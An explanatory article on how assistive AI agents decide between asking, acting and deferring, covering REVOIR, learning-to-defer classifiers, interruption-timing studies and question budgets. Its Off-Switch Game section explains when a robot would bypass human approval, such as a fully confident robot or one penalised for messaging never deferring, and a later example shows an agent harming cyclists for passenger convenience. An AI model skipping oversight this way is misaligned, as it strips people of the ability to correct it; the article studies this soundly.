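Sometimes the easiest way to find out what a person wants is to act and see whether they object. A correction is anything a person does after an action to change, stop or reverse it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that compares asking the person with acting and seeing whether they make a correction.

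REVOIR uses a language model to list a few things the user might want and weight each by how well it fits the conversation so far. At each turn, another prompt produces several possible questions. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each possible intent would reply, updates the weights, and estimates how good its next action would be. It then subtracts a penalty for the effort of reading and answering the question.

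REVOIR then estimates the value of acting immediately. If the user can object, the estimate accounts for the chance that they will correct the agent, the quality of the second attempt, and the user's effort in making the correction. The agent asks only if the best question has a higher estimated value than acting immediately.

In the bedroom example, whether the agent should act or ask depends on how often the speaker would notice and correct a mistake. Suppose the speaker is alone, a question reduces the value of the outcome by 0.15, and a correction reduces it by 0.3. Asking is then worth 0.85. Acting on the 65% guess is worth 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.7, or about 0.9, if the speaker corrects every mistake, but only 0.65 if the speaker never notices. The agent should therefore act if the speaker would catch more than about 82% of mistakes, and ask if the speaker would catch fewer. The speaker would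 probably notice an unwanted change to the lamp that often, but not an unwanted change to the heater.

REVOIR doesn't make this distinction in its question-answering tests. To save computing time, it sets the chance of a correction to 1 minus the weight of its leading guess. In effect, it assumes that users object whenever the guess is wrong, which is reasonable when a system shows an answer on a screen but not when it controls a heater.

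In those tests, the agent answered ambiguous factual questions for a simulated user. REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct its answers. With a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the most generous limits on message length, it asked 2.6 questions per conversation instead of 5.6, received 1.3 corrections, and gave slightly better answers. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were possible. One that kept asking until it was certain enough went from about four questions to ten.

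The household test used ADAPT, a text simulation in which an agent prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of relevant preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All the methods in this table used Llama-3.1-70B:

| Method | Satisfied, familiar users | Satisfied, new users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
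| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Policy trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no example users | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with example users | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Told every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

When given descriptions of other users as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the trained policy, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It came within ten percentage points of a model that was given every preference, despite having to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other methods could ask along the way.

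The decision rule accounts for only part of the improvement, because its value-of-information calculation depends on how well the agent estimates the user's preferences. The figures in the table come from a version that tracks each preference separately, so its confidence about the milk can be high even when its confidence about the toast is low. Another version weighed complete lists of preferences against each other. Without example users, it satisfied only 33–36%, about the same as an ordinary language-model agent that asked a similar number of questions.

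Ordinary agents did not ask better questions when they thought for longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort on the factual questions. Above the "low" level it asked very little, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the request. If so, a more powerful model in a home speaker could be more likely to act on its first interpretation.

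Language models played the users in all these experiments. For the factual questions, nine people at the university checked some of the conversations. In 72 of 89 cases, they agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory. REVOIR also coped when a fifth of the simulated replies were unhelpful, such as "Just go with your best guess." But no simulated user was driving or trying to get back to sleep. In the breakfast test, each question lowered the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where a perfect meal scored 1, so the result shows that REVOIR chose its few questions well but doesn't show that it can judge when an interruption is worthwhile. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss a question whose answer is useful only in combination with another.

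### Leaving the decision to a person

Deferral means leaving a decision to a person instead of making it. A simple model from AI safety research shows when deferring is worthwhile. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action with value U to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

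A robot that decides alone acts if the expected value of the action, E[U], is positive and otherwise does nothing, so its expected payoff is max(E[U], 0). A perfectly rational human who knows U would allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting for the human to decide is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0) and is strictly greater if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

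Suppose a home agent is considering turning off the heating because it estimates an 80% chance that the house is empty. Turning it off is worth 1 if the house is empty and −3 if someone is ill in bed, which has a 20% chance. If the agent decides alone, it will turn off the heating, for an expected value of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If it first messages the owner, who knows whether anyone is at home, it avoids the bad outcome and the expected value rises to 0.8. Asking therefore adds 0.6, minus the value lost by interrupting the owner.

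If the agent is 98% sure that the house is empty, deciding alone is worth 0.92 and deferring is worth 0.98. Deferring is better by only 0.06, so the agent will act alone if the penalty for interrupting the user is any larger than that. An agent that is completely certain expects to gain nothing from deferring, even if it is wrong.

One objection is that people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has a roughly correct estimate of what it should do, which the toddler lacks.

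The more certain an agent is, the more reliable its owner's answers must be for deferring to be the better choice. In the heating example, suppose the owner is equally likely to answer wrongly whether or not they want the action. If the agent is 80% certain, deferring is better as long as the owner errs less than 43% of the time. If it is 98% certain, the limit is about 6%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, a person allows an action with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to that person and a larger β means more random choices. With β = 1, the owner would approve a good decision about the heating 73% of the time and a bad one only 5% of the time. In the 80% example, deferring would be worth about 0.56, compared with 0.2 for acting without asking. Someone who has just woken up may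 not fit this model, since they could say "fine" to a serious question as easily as to a trivial one.

For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper proves that the advantage of deferring is

σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the human's probability of approving rises with U, and C is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain or the human has better judgement, and less reason when it strongly expects one choice to be right. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot designed to be as unsure as possible would have a strong incentive to defer but would be too inefficient to be useful.

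Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached similar conclusions for a robot that learns what a person values from their choices. In 1,000 simulations, they gave the robot 30 inconsistent comparisons from a simulated person. A version that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. They also proved that if communication is penalised, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise messages to the robot.

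That advice is hard to follow in a bedroom, where a message can wake someone. In the game, asking for approval and keeping the off switch are the same thing, but a home agent can turn off the purifier without asking and still leave the purifier's button working. The disturbance a question would cause is therefore a reason not to ask, but it is no reason to make the agent harder to override.

### Classifiers that can hand over a case

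A separate line of research trains software to choose between making a prediction and passing the case to a person. An early version, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, lets a classifier reject a case for a fixed penalty. A later approach, learning to defer, also considers how well the person would handle the case. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), if all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes a penalty for calling on the person, so the model defers only if its expected loss exceeds the person's by more than that penalty.

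Suppose a doorbell camera is 80% sure that a visitor is the neighbour, and the owner would be right 97% of the time after looking at the picture. The camera should send the picture if interrupting the owner is less than 17% as bad as making a mistake. At three in the morning, the same owner might be right only 75% of the time. The camera should then act on its own estimate, even if the owner wouldn't mind being asked.

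*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train such a system from past cases that include the expert's decisions. The system learns a classifier, which makes predictions, and a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the expert handles each case. The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly, so the paper introduces a substitute. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the substitute leads to the best rule for deferring.

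Recent work drops some of the simplifying assumptions. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person whose accuracy improves with practice and then declines with tiredness, so each deferred case affects how well they handle later ones. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a system that learns during use how often a language model is right at each level of stated confidence. Its feedback is delayed and comes only from the cases it has passed to people. A home agent would have the same kind of gap in its evidence, because if it never asks about the lamp, it gets no answers that could show it is wrong.

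An agent may also question some people more than others. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) notes that these systems tend to hand a disproportionate share of the rarer, harder types of case to people. In a household, the rare cases might be requests from a grandparent with a strong accent, who would then have to answer many more questions than everyone else.

Most of this research assumes that each case has a right answer that both the model and the expert are meant to find, as with a medical scan. That assumption fits the visitor at the door better than it fits "Turn it off". Only the person who gave that instruction knows the right answer, so a training set would have to record what they meant.

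### Who chooses the utilities

The numbers in the bedroom example are invented, but a real agent needs a source for them. LookOut had default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that setting the thresholds still implies a judgement about utilities. For example, if a person lets an agent act instead of doing nothing only when its guess is more than 90% likely to be right, they are treating a mistake as nine times as bad as a success is good. People may find it easier to say how many correct guesses would make up for one wrong one than to state a utility.

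Few people will adjust such settings for every device, so the manufacturer's defaults will usually apply. The manufacturer's interests may differ from the user's. For example, a company that earns money when people shop by voice has a reason to treat an unwanted purchase as a minor nuisance and a confirmation question as a serious one.

Current methods also use crude measures of how disruptive an interruption is. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and describe this as a first approximation. In the factual tests, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base the penalty on length and apply it only when a message exceeds a set number of words. An agent that whispered "The purifier?" next to a sleeping partner would therefore incur no penalty, even though it could wake them.

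### When the probabilities are wrong

A threshold is useful only if the agent's probabilities match reality. Suppose the agent reports 90% confidence in cases where it is right 70% of the time. With the speaker alone in the bedroom, it would turn off the purifier, for a true expected utility of 0.7, when asking would have given about 0.84. The opposite error loses less utility. An agent that reports 70% when it is right 90% of the time would ask, for an expected utility of 0.85, when acting would have given 0.9.

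Overconfidence does much more harm when the stakes are higher. Suppose the partner is asleep, the speaker has asthma, and the agent reports 95% confidence when the true probability is 70%. Acting has an expected utility of −0.5, compared with about 0.54 for asking. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for illnesses, where mistakes mattered more.

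Another weakness of value-of-information methods is that they usually use the same beliefs to choose an action and to judge whether a question is worth asking. In the factual tests, REVOIR considered five possible intents at a time. If the speaker means the blinking light on a phone charger and the charger isn't on the list, the agent gives no weight to the possibility that a question would reveal it. The agent can then be confident and wrong, and act without asking. Keeping some probability for "something else", as in the bedroom calculation, helps only if the agent estimates that probability well.

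### Trading one person's comfort against another's

So far, p has meant the probability that the speaker wants the action, which leaves out the sleeping partner with hay fever. A designer could include the partner by adding their utility to the speaker's, though the partner still wouldn't have agreed to the agent's choice. Suppose the speaker certainly wants the purifier off, and leaving it on is worth 0.2. If the partner would lose 0.5, turning it off is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent turns it off. If the partner would lose 0.9, turning it off is worth only 0.1, so the agent leaves it on.

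Adding utilities allows the kind of trades that people who live together make all the time, whereas a rule that nobody may ever lose anything would stop an agent from switching on a light. But adding utilities requires a common scale, and Benavoli and colleagues point out that preferences learned from someone's choices have no absolute scale. An agent can learn from the partner's choices that they prefer clean air to silence, but not whether that preference is stronger than the speaker's wish for quiet.

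The approach is least convincing when one person gets the convenience and another bears a small risk of serious harm. Suppose a passenger in a parked car asks the agent to open the rear door. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the door will hit a passing cyclist, and the designer has set the utility of a collision at −100, so the expected harm is 0.1. If asking the passenger to check has a utility of −0.15, then by this calculation the agent should open the door without asking. Over a million such requests, the agent would hit about a thousand cyclists to spare passengers a small annoyance. Setting the collision at −1,000 would make the agent ask, but the cyclists' safety would still depend on a number they had no part in choosing.

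An agent could instead check permission first and compare utilities only among the permitted actions. It then couldn't harm a cyclist, however much the passenger would gain. This would stop the agent from acting without consent just because the action is convenient enough. The agent would still need a rule for which effects are too slight to need anyone's permission, and the expected-utility calculation doesn't supply one.

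Benavoli and colleagues also analyse a human whose several goals can conflict. They compare actions on each goal separately, without adding them up. The same mathematics could represent two people in one bed. If turning off the purifier is better for one and worse for the other, the robot has no best choice. Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot facing several goals to be more uncertain and defer more often, but their model has only one person to defer to. In the bedroom, the person who is awake can say what "it" means, but the partner has the stronger claim to decide about the purifier.

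## Choosing when to ask and how often

Besides asking at once or not at all, the bedside agent can wait. It could avoid waking anyone by asking the partner with hay fever at breakfast whether it may turn off the purifier at night.

An agent that considers only its own questions will underestimate how much they disturb a person, because all of the person's devices compete for the same attention. Suppose a speaker, a phone, a car, a watch and a pair of glasses each save one question until breakfast. Each agent estimates that its one short question will be a minor nuisance, but the person faces five of them in one meal.

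### Measuring an interruption

Researchers measure the harm from an interruption by timing how long people take to resume or finish a task, counting their mistakes, and asking how annoyed or anxious they felt. *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) reports a controlled experiment with 50 people that measured completion time, errors, annoyance and anxiety. Bailey, Konstan and Carlis (2001) found that interruptions harm both performance and mood, and that the harm depends on how much mental effort the person is making when interrupted.

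*A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) cites research that attributes the time lost in an interruption to two switches, from the task to the notification and back. It also describes a laboratory study in which only sufficiently complex interrupting tasks slowed people down and caused mistakes. A yes-or-no question may therefore do less harm than a choice between six options. *Counting the Wait* (2026) attributes the slow return to memory, because a suspended goal fades and the person needs a cue to recall it. A cook interrupted while counting spoonfuls of flour can't recover the count by looking in the bowl, but a cook interrupted between two steps of the recipe can see what comes next.

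A task boundary is the moment between two steps. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) describes statistical models that detected these boundaries reasonably well. People were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications were held until a boundary than when they arrived immediately.

Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, tested delayed messages with 41 people who rode as passengers in a simulated self-driving car. Some of the time, the passengers did a counting task on a phone, with regular breaks for advertisements. When the car was going to arrive later than expected, one version of its agent said so immediately, and another waited 20 seconds for a break in the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, passengers rated the interruption 4.02 on average for the immediate message and 2.56 for the delayed one. They found both about equally useful.

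The break may explain only part of the result. When passengers watched a video without breaks, delaying a message about a blocked drop-off point by 20 seconds lowered the rating from 4.34 to 2.51. The ratings also seem to depend on how the agent behaves the rest of the time. Both versions announced an emergency vehicle at the same moment and in the same words, but passengers rated the announcement as slightly more interrupting when it came from the version that spoke less.

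That version also left three events unannounced. Passengers felt less interrupted, but they missed some of the information. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the average usefulness rating was 4.71 with a message and 2.39 without one. Passengers' pupils also widened more when the car was silent. Since pupils tend to widen with mental effort, passengers may have been working out for themselves whether the car had noticed the pedestrian. But these messages were announcements, which need no answer, and nobody in the study was driving.

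### Waiting for a red light

An agent should hold a question as long as the expected drop in disruption to the user outweighs the downsides of waiting, which include any delay to the task and the risk that the answer comes too late to be useful.

To apply this rule in a car, the agent must identify good moments to ask. Semmens, Martelaro and colleagues (2019), in *Is Now A Good Time?*, had 63 people drive a 25.8-kilometre loop of motorway, suburban and city roads. Every 30 to 120 seconds, a recorded voice asked, "Is now a good time?" Drivers were told to imagine that the car had non-critical information for them. They said yes to 78% of the 2,734 prompts, most readily when driving straight at a steady speed or stopped. The word "red" appeared 107 times in their reasons for saying yes and once in their reasons for saying no. They said yes less readily when turning, merging or braking. Drivers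 who had strayed from the route said no 33% of the time, compared with 19% for those on it.

Suppose the driver with two medical appointments asks for directions while merging onto a busy road. The two routes split at a fork after three sets of traffic lights. In this invented example, the penalty for interrupting the driver is 0.30 during the merge, 0.05 at a red light, and 0.40 just before the fork, where the driver would have to listen, decide and change lanes almost at once.

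If each light is red half the time, the chance that at least one of the three is red is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The agent can wait to ask until the first red light, or until the fork if every light is green. The expected disruption is then 0.875 × 0.05 + 0.125 × 0.40, or about 0.09, which is 0.21 lower than if it asked now. The agent should wait, because the delay does almost no harm while the two routes are the same.

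The agent should repeat the calculation as conditions change. Suppose the first two lights are green and the car is now driving straight at a steady speed, where the interruption cost is 0.12. With one light left, waiting has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40, or about 0.23, so the agent should ask now. An agent that spoke only at red lights would have a 50% chance of reaching the fork without an answer.

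Delaying some questions does more harm with every minute. If rain is coming through the sunroof, the damage might count as 0.15 a minute. Waiting for a red light two minutes away would reduce the harm of interrupting by 0.25 but add 0.30 in damage, so the agent should ask immediately, even while the driver is merging.

A spoken question still takes some attention from the road. Semmens and colleagues cite a review of 15 studies, which found that people generally drove at least as well with speech interfaces as with manual ones (they drifted less within their lane, for example), but worse than with no interface. They also cite a simulator study in which people drove worse when the speech recognition was less accurate. An agent that often mishears answers should therefore treat its questions as more disruptive when deciding whether to ask.

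Drivers' responses also depend on what the assistant asks about. *ProVoice* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated assistant. On average, 82.5% of drivers were likely to approve a suggestion faster if it directly concerned the journey, such as a new route or a parking space, than if it concerned something like a work appointment. Speed is an ambiguous measure, though, because a driver who approves without thinking also answers quickly.

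Drivers also differ a lot. In the study by Semmens and colleagues, some drivers never said no, while others refused more than half the time. *Non-Emergency Notification Timing in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Gupta and Martelaro, 2025) describes four groups of people in a simulated self-driving car. Some were always available, some put their other activity first, some decided by what that activity involved, and some decided by their state of mind. An agent could start with an average estimate of how disruptive a question is in each situation and adjust it to the driver.

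### When people at home accept a question

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?*, put a home-made smart speaker in 20 shared dormitory rooms in South Korea. For a week, it asked the 40 residents whether it was a good time to talk. They were to imagine a service that needed a decision from them, such as reordering toilet paper or booking a film. The residents said yes in 53% of 3,500 responses, but the share varied widely with what they were doing:

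| Activity | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Just back from outside the building | 98% |
| Using the internet or a phone | 92% |
| Resting | 85% |
| Watching videos | 72% |
| Eating | 60% |
| About to leave the building | 37% |
| Playing a video game | 36% |
| Working or studying | 21% |
| Preparing to sleep | 11% |

Task boundaries mattered here as well. When the speaker asked at random times, residents who were working or studying said yes 18% of the time. When it asked just as they were about to start, they said yes 73% of the time, although this figure comes from only 41 responses. Having a roommate present lowered the overall share of yes answers only from 55% to 50%. Some residents refused because they didn't want to disturb their roommate.

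One resident explained why bedtime was a bad moment: "If I talk, then I become awake." This fits the bedroom example, but someone who has just said "Turn it off" is already paying attention to the device and may expect a reply. The figures are therefore a better guide to unprompted questions than to questions about a request the person has just made. They also come from students, and no conversation followed when the students said yes.

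*May I Interrupt?*, an online survey about speakers that start conversations, found that people rated eight imagined scenarios surprisingly positively, though some worried about privacy. People may be less positive about a speaker that actually interrupts them.

### Several agents and one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who oversees several AI agents, each with its own task that lacks one piece of information. For example, an agent planning a family's weekend drive may not know whether the grandmother is coming. Her answer might be in an email, and the agent can compare charging stops until it finds out.

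The model divides time into equal periods. In each period, an agent can search its records or continue with work that doesn't depend on the missing information. It can also send the person a question, which stays pending until the person answers it. The person is available in any period with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period. If an agent finds the answer first, it withdraws its question.

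The aim is to keep the expected total of four costs as low as possible:

- *w* for each period in which a task is unfinished, with a higher *w* for more urgent tasks
- *c* for each search
- *κ* for each question sent, because the notification interrupts the person
- *η* for each answer, because answering takes effort

Suppose an agent has finished its other work and sent its question, but the person is unavailable. It should search again if

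q × (η + w ÷ a) > c

Here q is the probability that the next search succeeds, which falls with every failure. A successful search spares the person the effort of answering and saves an average wait of 1 ÷ a periods. In the paper's example, w and η are 1, c is 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The records have a 60% chance of containing the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. With these values, the agent should stop searching after five failures.

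When the agent should ask depends on how disruptive the notification is. In the same example, it should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60.

An agent with other work to do can have more reason to ask early, because the answer may arrive while it is working. In one example, adding a unit of work changes the best first step from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw their questions can have the same effect, because they can then ask without giving up the search.

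Wang and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks. This conclusion is sound but depends heavily on κ. In their example of withdrawal, the total cost falls only from 3.60 to 3.55. The tasks finish sooner, but the person receives more notifications and answers more questions. If κ were 1.1 instead of 1, the reduction would disappear. For an agent that may wake someone, κ is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate.

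When several questions are pending, the best one to answer first can depend on all the others. Wang and colleagues give an example in which task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in its records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first while A's agent searches, because A will probably not need them. Wang and colleagues also prove that no method that scores each task separately always gives the best order. A car and a speaker that each rank their own questions will therefore sometimes get the order wrong, so they need a shared queue.

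Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so the researchers propose a shortcut. It adds up how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by needing the same person. If both tasks in a pair are stuck until the person answers, the amount is the smaller of their urgency weights divided by *a*. For example, if the weights are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time (*a* = 0.5), the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the amount is 2.

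In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the shortcut's total cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible and 18–31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking. The researchers also had language-model agents choose suppliers for a company. When searching was expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, the shortcut lowered the cost by 11.2% on average compared with a method that ignored the other agents' needs. The two methods did equally well when searching was still expensive but the person was always available.

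In the model, a notification has the same κ at noon and at three in the morning, and *a* describes only how soon an answer comes, so a household version would need a κ that changes with the person's situation. The model's agents also never act on a guess, although guessing is often the best choice when controlling a lamp.

### Limiting the number of questions

A simpler way to protect someone's attention is to limit how many questions an agent may ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit an interruption budget. Each message with an optional request uses one unit, whether it asks for a missing detail, seeks a confirmation that the rules don't require, or invites a reply to a suggestion. When the budget runs out, the system blocks further optional questions and the agent has to continue with the information it has.

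Identity checks and confirmations that the service's rules require don't count toward the limit on clarifying questions, unless the message also contains an optional question. This is sensible because an agent that has used up its questions should still get any required confirmation. But the exception relies on a written list of actions that need confirmation, and most households, unlike an airline, have never made one.

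The researchers also score how demanding each question is. A language model rates its readability, r, from 0 to 20 and its value, v, from 0 to 10. A question has a high value if the task needs the answer, only the user can give it, and the user hasn't already done so. The attention cost of the question is

1 + (1 − r ÷ 20) + (1 − v ÷ 10)

A question with r = 16 and v = 8 therefore has a cost of 1.4. Two human annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time.

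The benchmark tests eight language models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, and on a shopping website. The simulated users reveal their preferences only when asked. Compared with unlimited questions, the budgets had these effects:

| Questions allowed per task | Fall in attention cost | Loss of task score (out of 100) | Benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
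| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The last column shows what the models lose under a budget better than their total score does, because they would have earned much of that score without asking anything. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the total score, of which the models kept 86–94%. Telling the models to ask sparingly, without a fixed limit, lowered the attention cost by only 16%.

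When the agent checked each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier answers, the cost fell by another 13% and the score dropped only a little. Without the memory, this check made the questions slightly worse. A household agent would need a memory that covers all its devices, so that the kitchen speaker doesn't repeat a question the car has already asked.

The best limit on how many questions an agent may ask depends on how well its model asks them. On the phone company's tasks, GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and gained 31.9 points compared with asking none, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points. The researchers also weighed score against the user's attention. Under one example weighting, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one.

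These budgets apply to one task at a time, so a family that makes 40 requests a day could still face 40 questions with a budget of one per request. A daily budget for the whole household would prevent this, but an agent might use its last question on the curtains and have none left for the oven. One solution is to require a larger benefit from each question as the budget runs down. Suppose a question would improve the outcome by 0.20 and the agent rates the harm of interrupting at 0.15. The agent would normally ask, but if only two questions remain, it could require the benefit to exceed the harm by at least 0.10 and make its best guess instead.

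### Misjudged moments, late questions and bundles

Agents rely on sensors to time their questions well, but sensors often misread what people are doing. Semmens and colleagues trained a model to recognize bad moments from a car's speed, steering, brake and accelerator. When they set it to catch 80% of the bad moments, it allowed the car to speak in only 35% of the good ones. Even giving the model perfect knowledge of the car's next three seconds improved this only somewhat. The readings couldn't show, for instance, that one driver was "changing lanes in front of the Ferrari."

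The dormitory speaker had similar trouble. It used a camera to detect movement and try to catch people between activities. Of the 694 questions it asked after detecting movement, only 147 came at a change of activity. In 264 cases someone was arriving or leaving, and in 283 they were doing something else, such as stretching or hanging up laundry. Arrivals and departures both set off the camera, but residents said yes to 96% of questions when they arrived and 35% when they left.

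More sensors could reduce these errors, but they would also collect more information about people. The dormitory camera photographed the whole room every three seconds. Cha and colleagues blurred the pictures and saved only the outlines of what had changed. Even so, the speaker couldn't detect whether anyone was in the room, so the residents had to report when they came and went. A camera that could distinguish studying from resting would have to monitor both roommates closely all day to prevent a few badly timed questions. For many homes, the clock, the lights and the most recent command may be enough for choosing when to ask.

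An agent can also wait too long. One passenger in the study by Hamid and colleagues was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely." A postponed question therefore needs a deadline, at which the agent asks it, acts without an answer or drops it. Clarifying questions tend to expire sooner than consent questions. Asking at breakfast what "Turn it off" meant at two in the morning would be of little use, but the partner's answer about the purifier would still be useful the next night.

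Agents that save up questions are likely to ask several at once, which spares the person some switching between tasks. Suppose each interruption carries a fixed penalty of 0.10, plus 0.03 for each answer. Five separate questions then total 0.65, while five in one message total 0.25. A budget that counts messages gives agents another reason to combine questions, and messages in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues already contained about two questions on average.

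People may stop reading when questions are bundled. If they answer 2% of single questions wrongly but 10% of bundled ones, a bundle of five produces 0.4 more wrong answers on average. Bundling also avoids 0.40 units of harm from interruptions, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than 1 unit of harm. That may be true of four questions about curtains and lamps. If the fifth is whether the cleaner may unlock the front door, the agent should ask it separately, because someone who taps "yes to all" may not have read it.

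## Answering yes or no without speaking

One of the dormitory residents turned down questions at bedtime because talking would wake them up. A nod or a tap might have bothered them less. Apple (2024) announced that people wearing its AirPods Pro earphones would be able to nod to accept a call or message announced by the voice assistant Siri, or shake their head to dismiss it. Apple recommended this for crowded or quiet places. Apple's *Announce Notifications with Siri on AirPods or Beats* now lists several other models that can do this if the wearer turns on head gestures and Siri's announcements.

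People nod, glance around and touch their glasses for reasons unrelated to a device, so an agent that accepts silent replies has to pick out the few movements that are meant as answers.

### What each channel senses

*Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for augmented-reality headsets, which add images to the wearer's view. The prototype offers help unprompted and lets the wearer reply with their head, hands, eyes or voice.

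Headsets and earphones can detect a nod with motion sensors. *Headar* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a wearable radar to let people answer a smartwatch's prompts with their heads. Sensible Agent counts a nod or a shake only if the head changes direction three or four times within a set period. A single dip of the head changes direction only once or twice, so the wearer has to nod about twice. To choose between three options, they tilt their head left, right or back.

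Even a perfectly detected nod may not be an answer. According to *Head, posture, and full-body gestures in unscripted dyadic conversations in noise* (2025), listeners often nod to encourage a speaker to continue. A head shake usually means disagreement, but that depends on the culture, and it can also express confusion. An agent should therefore ignore nods made before it finishes its question, and it can't rely on nods at all while the wearer is talking to someone.

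Sensible Agent recognises hand gestures by tracking the finger joints. It accepts a thumb pointing up or down, or one to three raised fingers. The wearer must hold the gesture for one second, which filters out most hand shapes made in passing. Someone carrying shopping cannot use these gestures.

Replying by gaze means looking at an option for long enough to select it. Sensible Agent requires 3.5 seconds, which is too long for a driver to look away from the road, and it estimates gaze from the direction of the head. The prototype turns gaze replies off when a question is only spoken, because there is nothing to look at. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 papers, describes a quicker method called EyeGesener, which bounces sound off the skin around the eyes to detect a deliberate glance out and back. In a live test with eight people, it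 scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 means no missed or mistaken gestures, but accidental commands were still a problem.

A device needs only a microphone to detect a hum. Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell an approving "uh-huh" from a disapproving "mmm-mm", using 30 recordings of each and 120 of background noise. Humming doesn't work in loud places. In the bedroom, the clock could show "Purifier?" and wait for a hum, but it might mistake a murmur from the sleeping partner for a yes.

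A button press is easier to interpret because the button senses pressure in one place and can require a long press. Apple's *Use controls and gestures with your AirPods* describes pressing and holding the earphone's stem to start Siri. The cook with dough on both hands can't press a button, and neither can someone across the room from the device.

Some experimental glasses turn the frame into a touch surface. RimSense, by Gao and colleagues, vibrates the frame and measures how a finger changes the vibration. Its tests did not cover accidental touches by people adjusting their glasses, though adjusting them may be the most common reason for touching them. FingerGlass reads fingerprints at the temple and recognised 95–98% of commands from 12 people. Because the wearer first registers their fingerprints, a similar sensor could perhaps also check who is answering. That would be useful for consent,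 since a nod from someone who has borrowed a pair of earphones looks much like a nod from the owner.

A wristband can pick up the electrical activity of contracting muscles, even if the fingers barely move or the room is dark. Meta (2025) has developed one and emphasises that it does not sense brain signals. Kaifosh and Reardon (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, trained Meta's software on recordings from many people and tested it on 24 others. In a computer task, it recognised 89–95% of each type of pinch, tap and thumb swipe.

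The choice of gestures for "yes" and "no" affects how often the software confuses them. In these tests, it read 2.6% of middle-finger pinches as index-finger pinches, but only 0.1% of downward thumb swipes as upward ones. If an index-finger pinch meant "yes" and a middle-finger pinch meant "no", about one refusal in 40 would become an approval. With an upward swipe for "yes" and a downward swipe for "no", it would be one in 1,000. Participants caused some of these errors themselves. They were responding to prompts, so the figures don't show how often cooking or typing would accidentally trigger a "yes" or "no". In earlier wristbands and armbands, changes in arm posture and shifting electrodes often made the readings unreliable.

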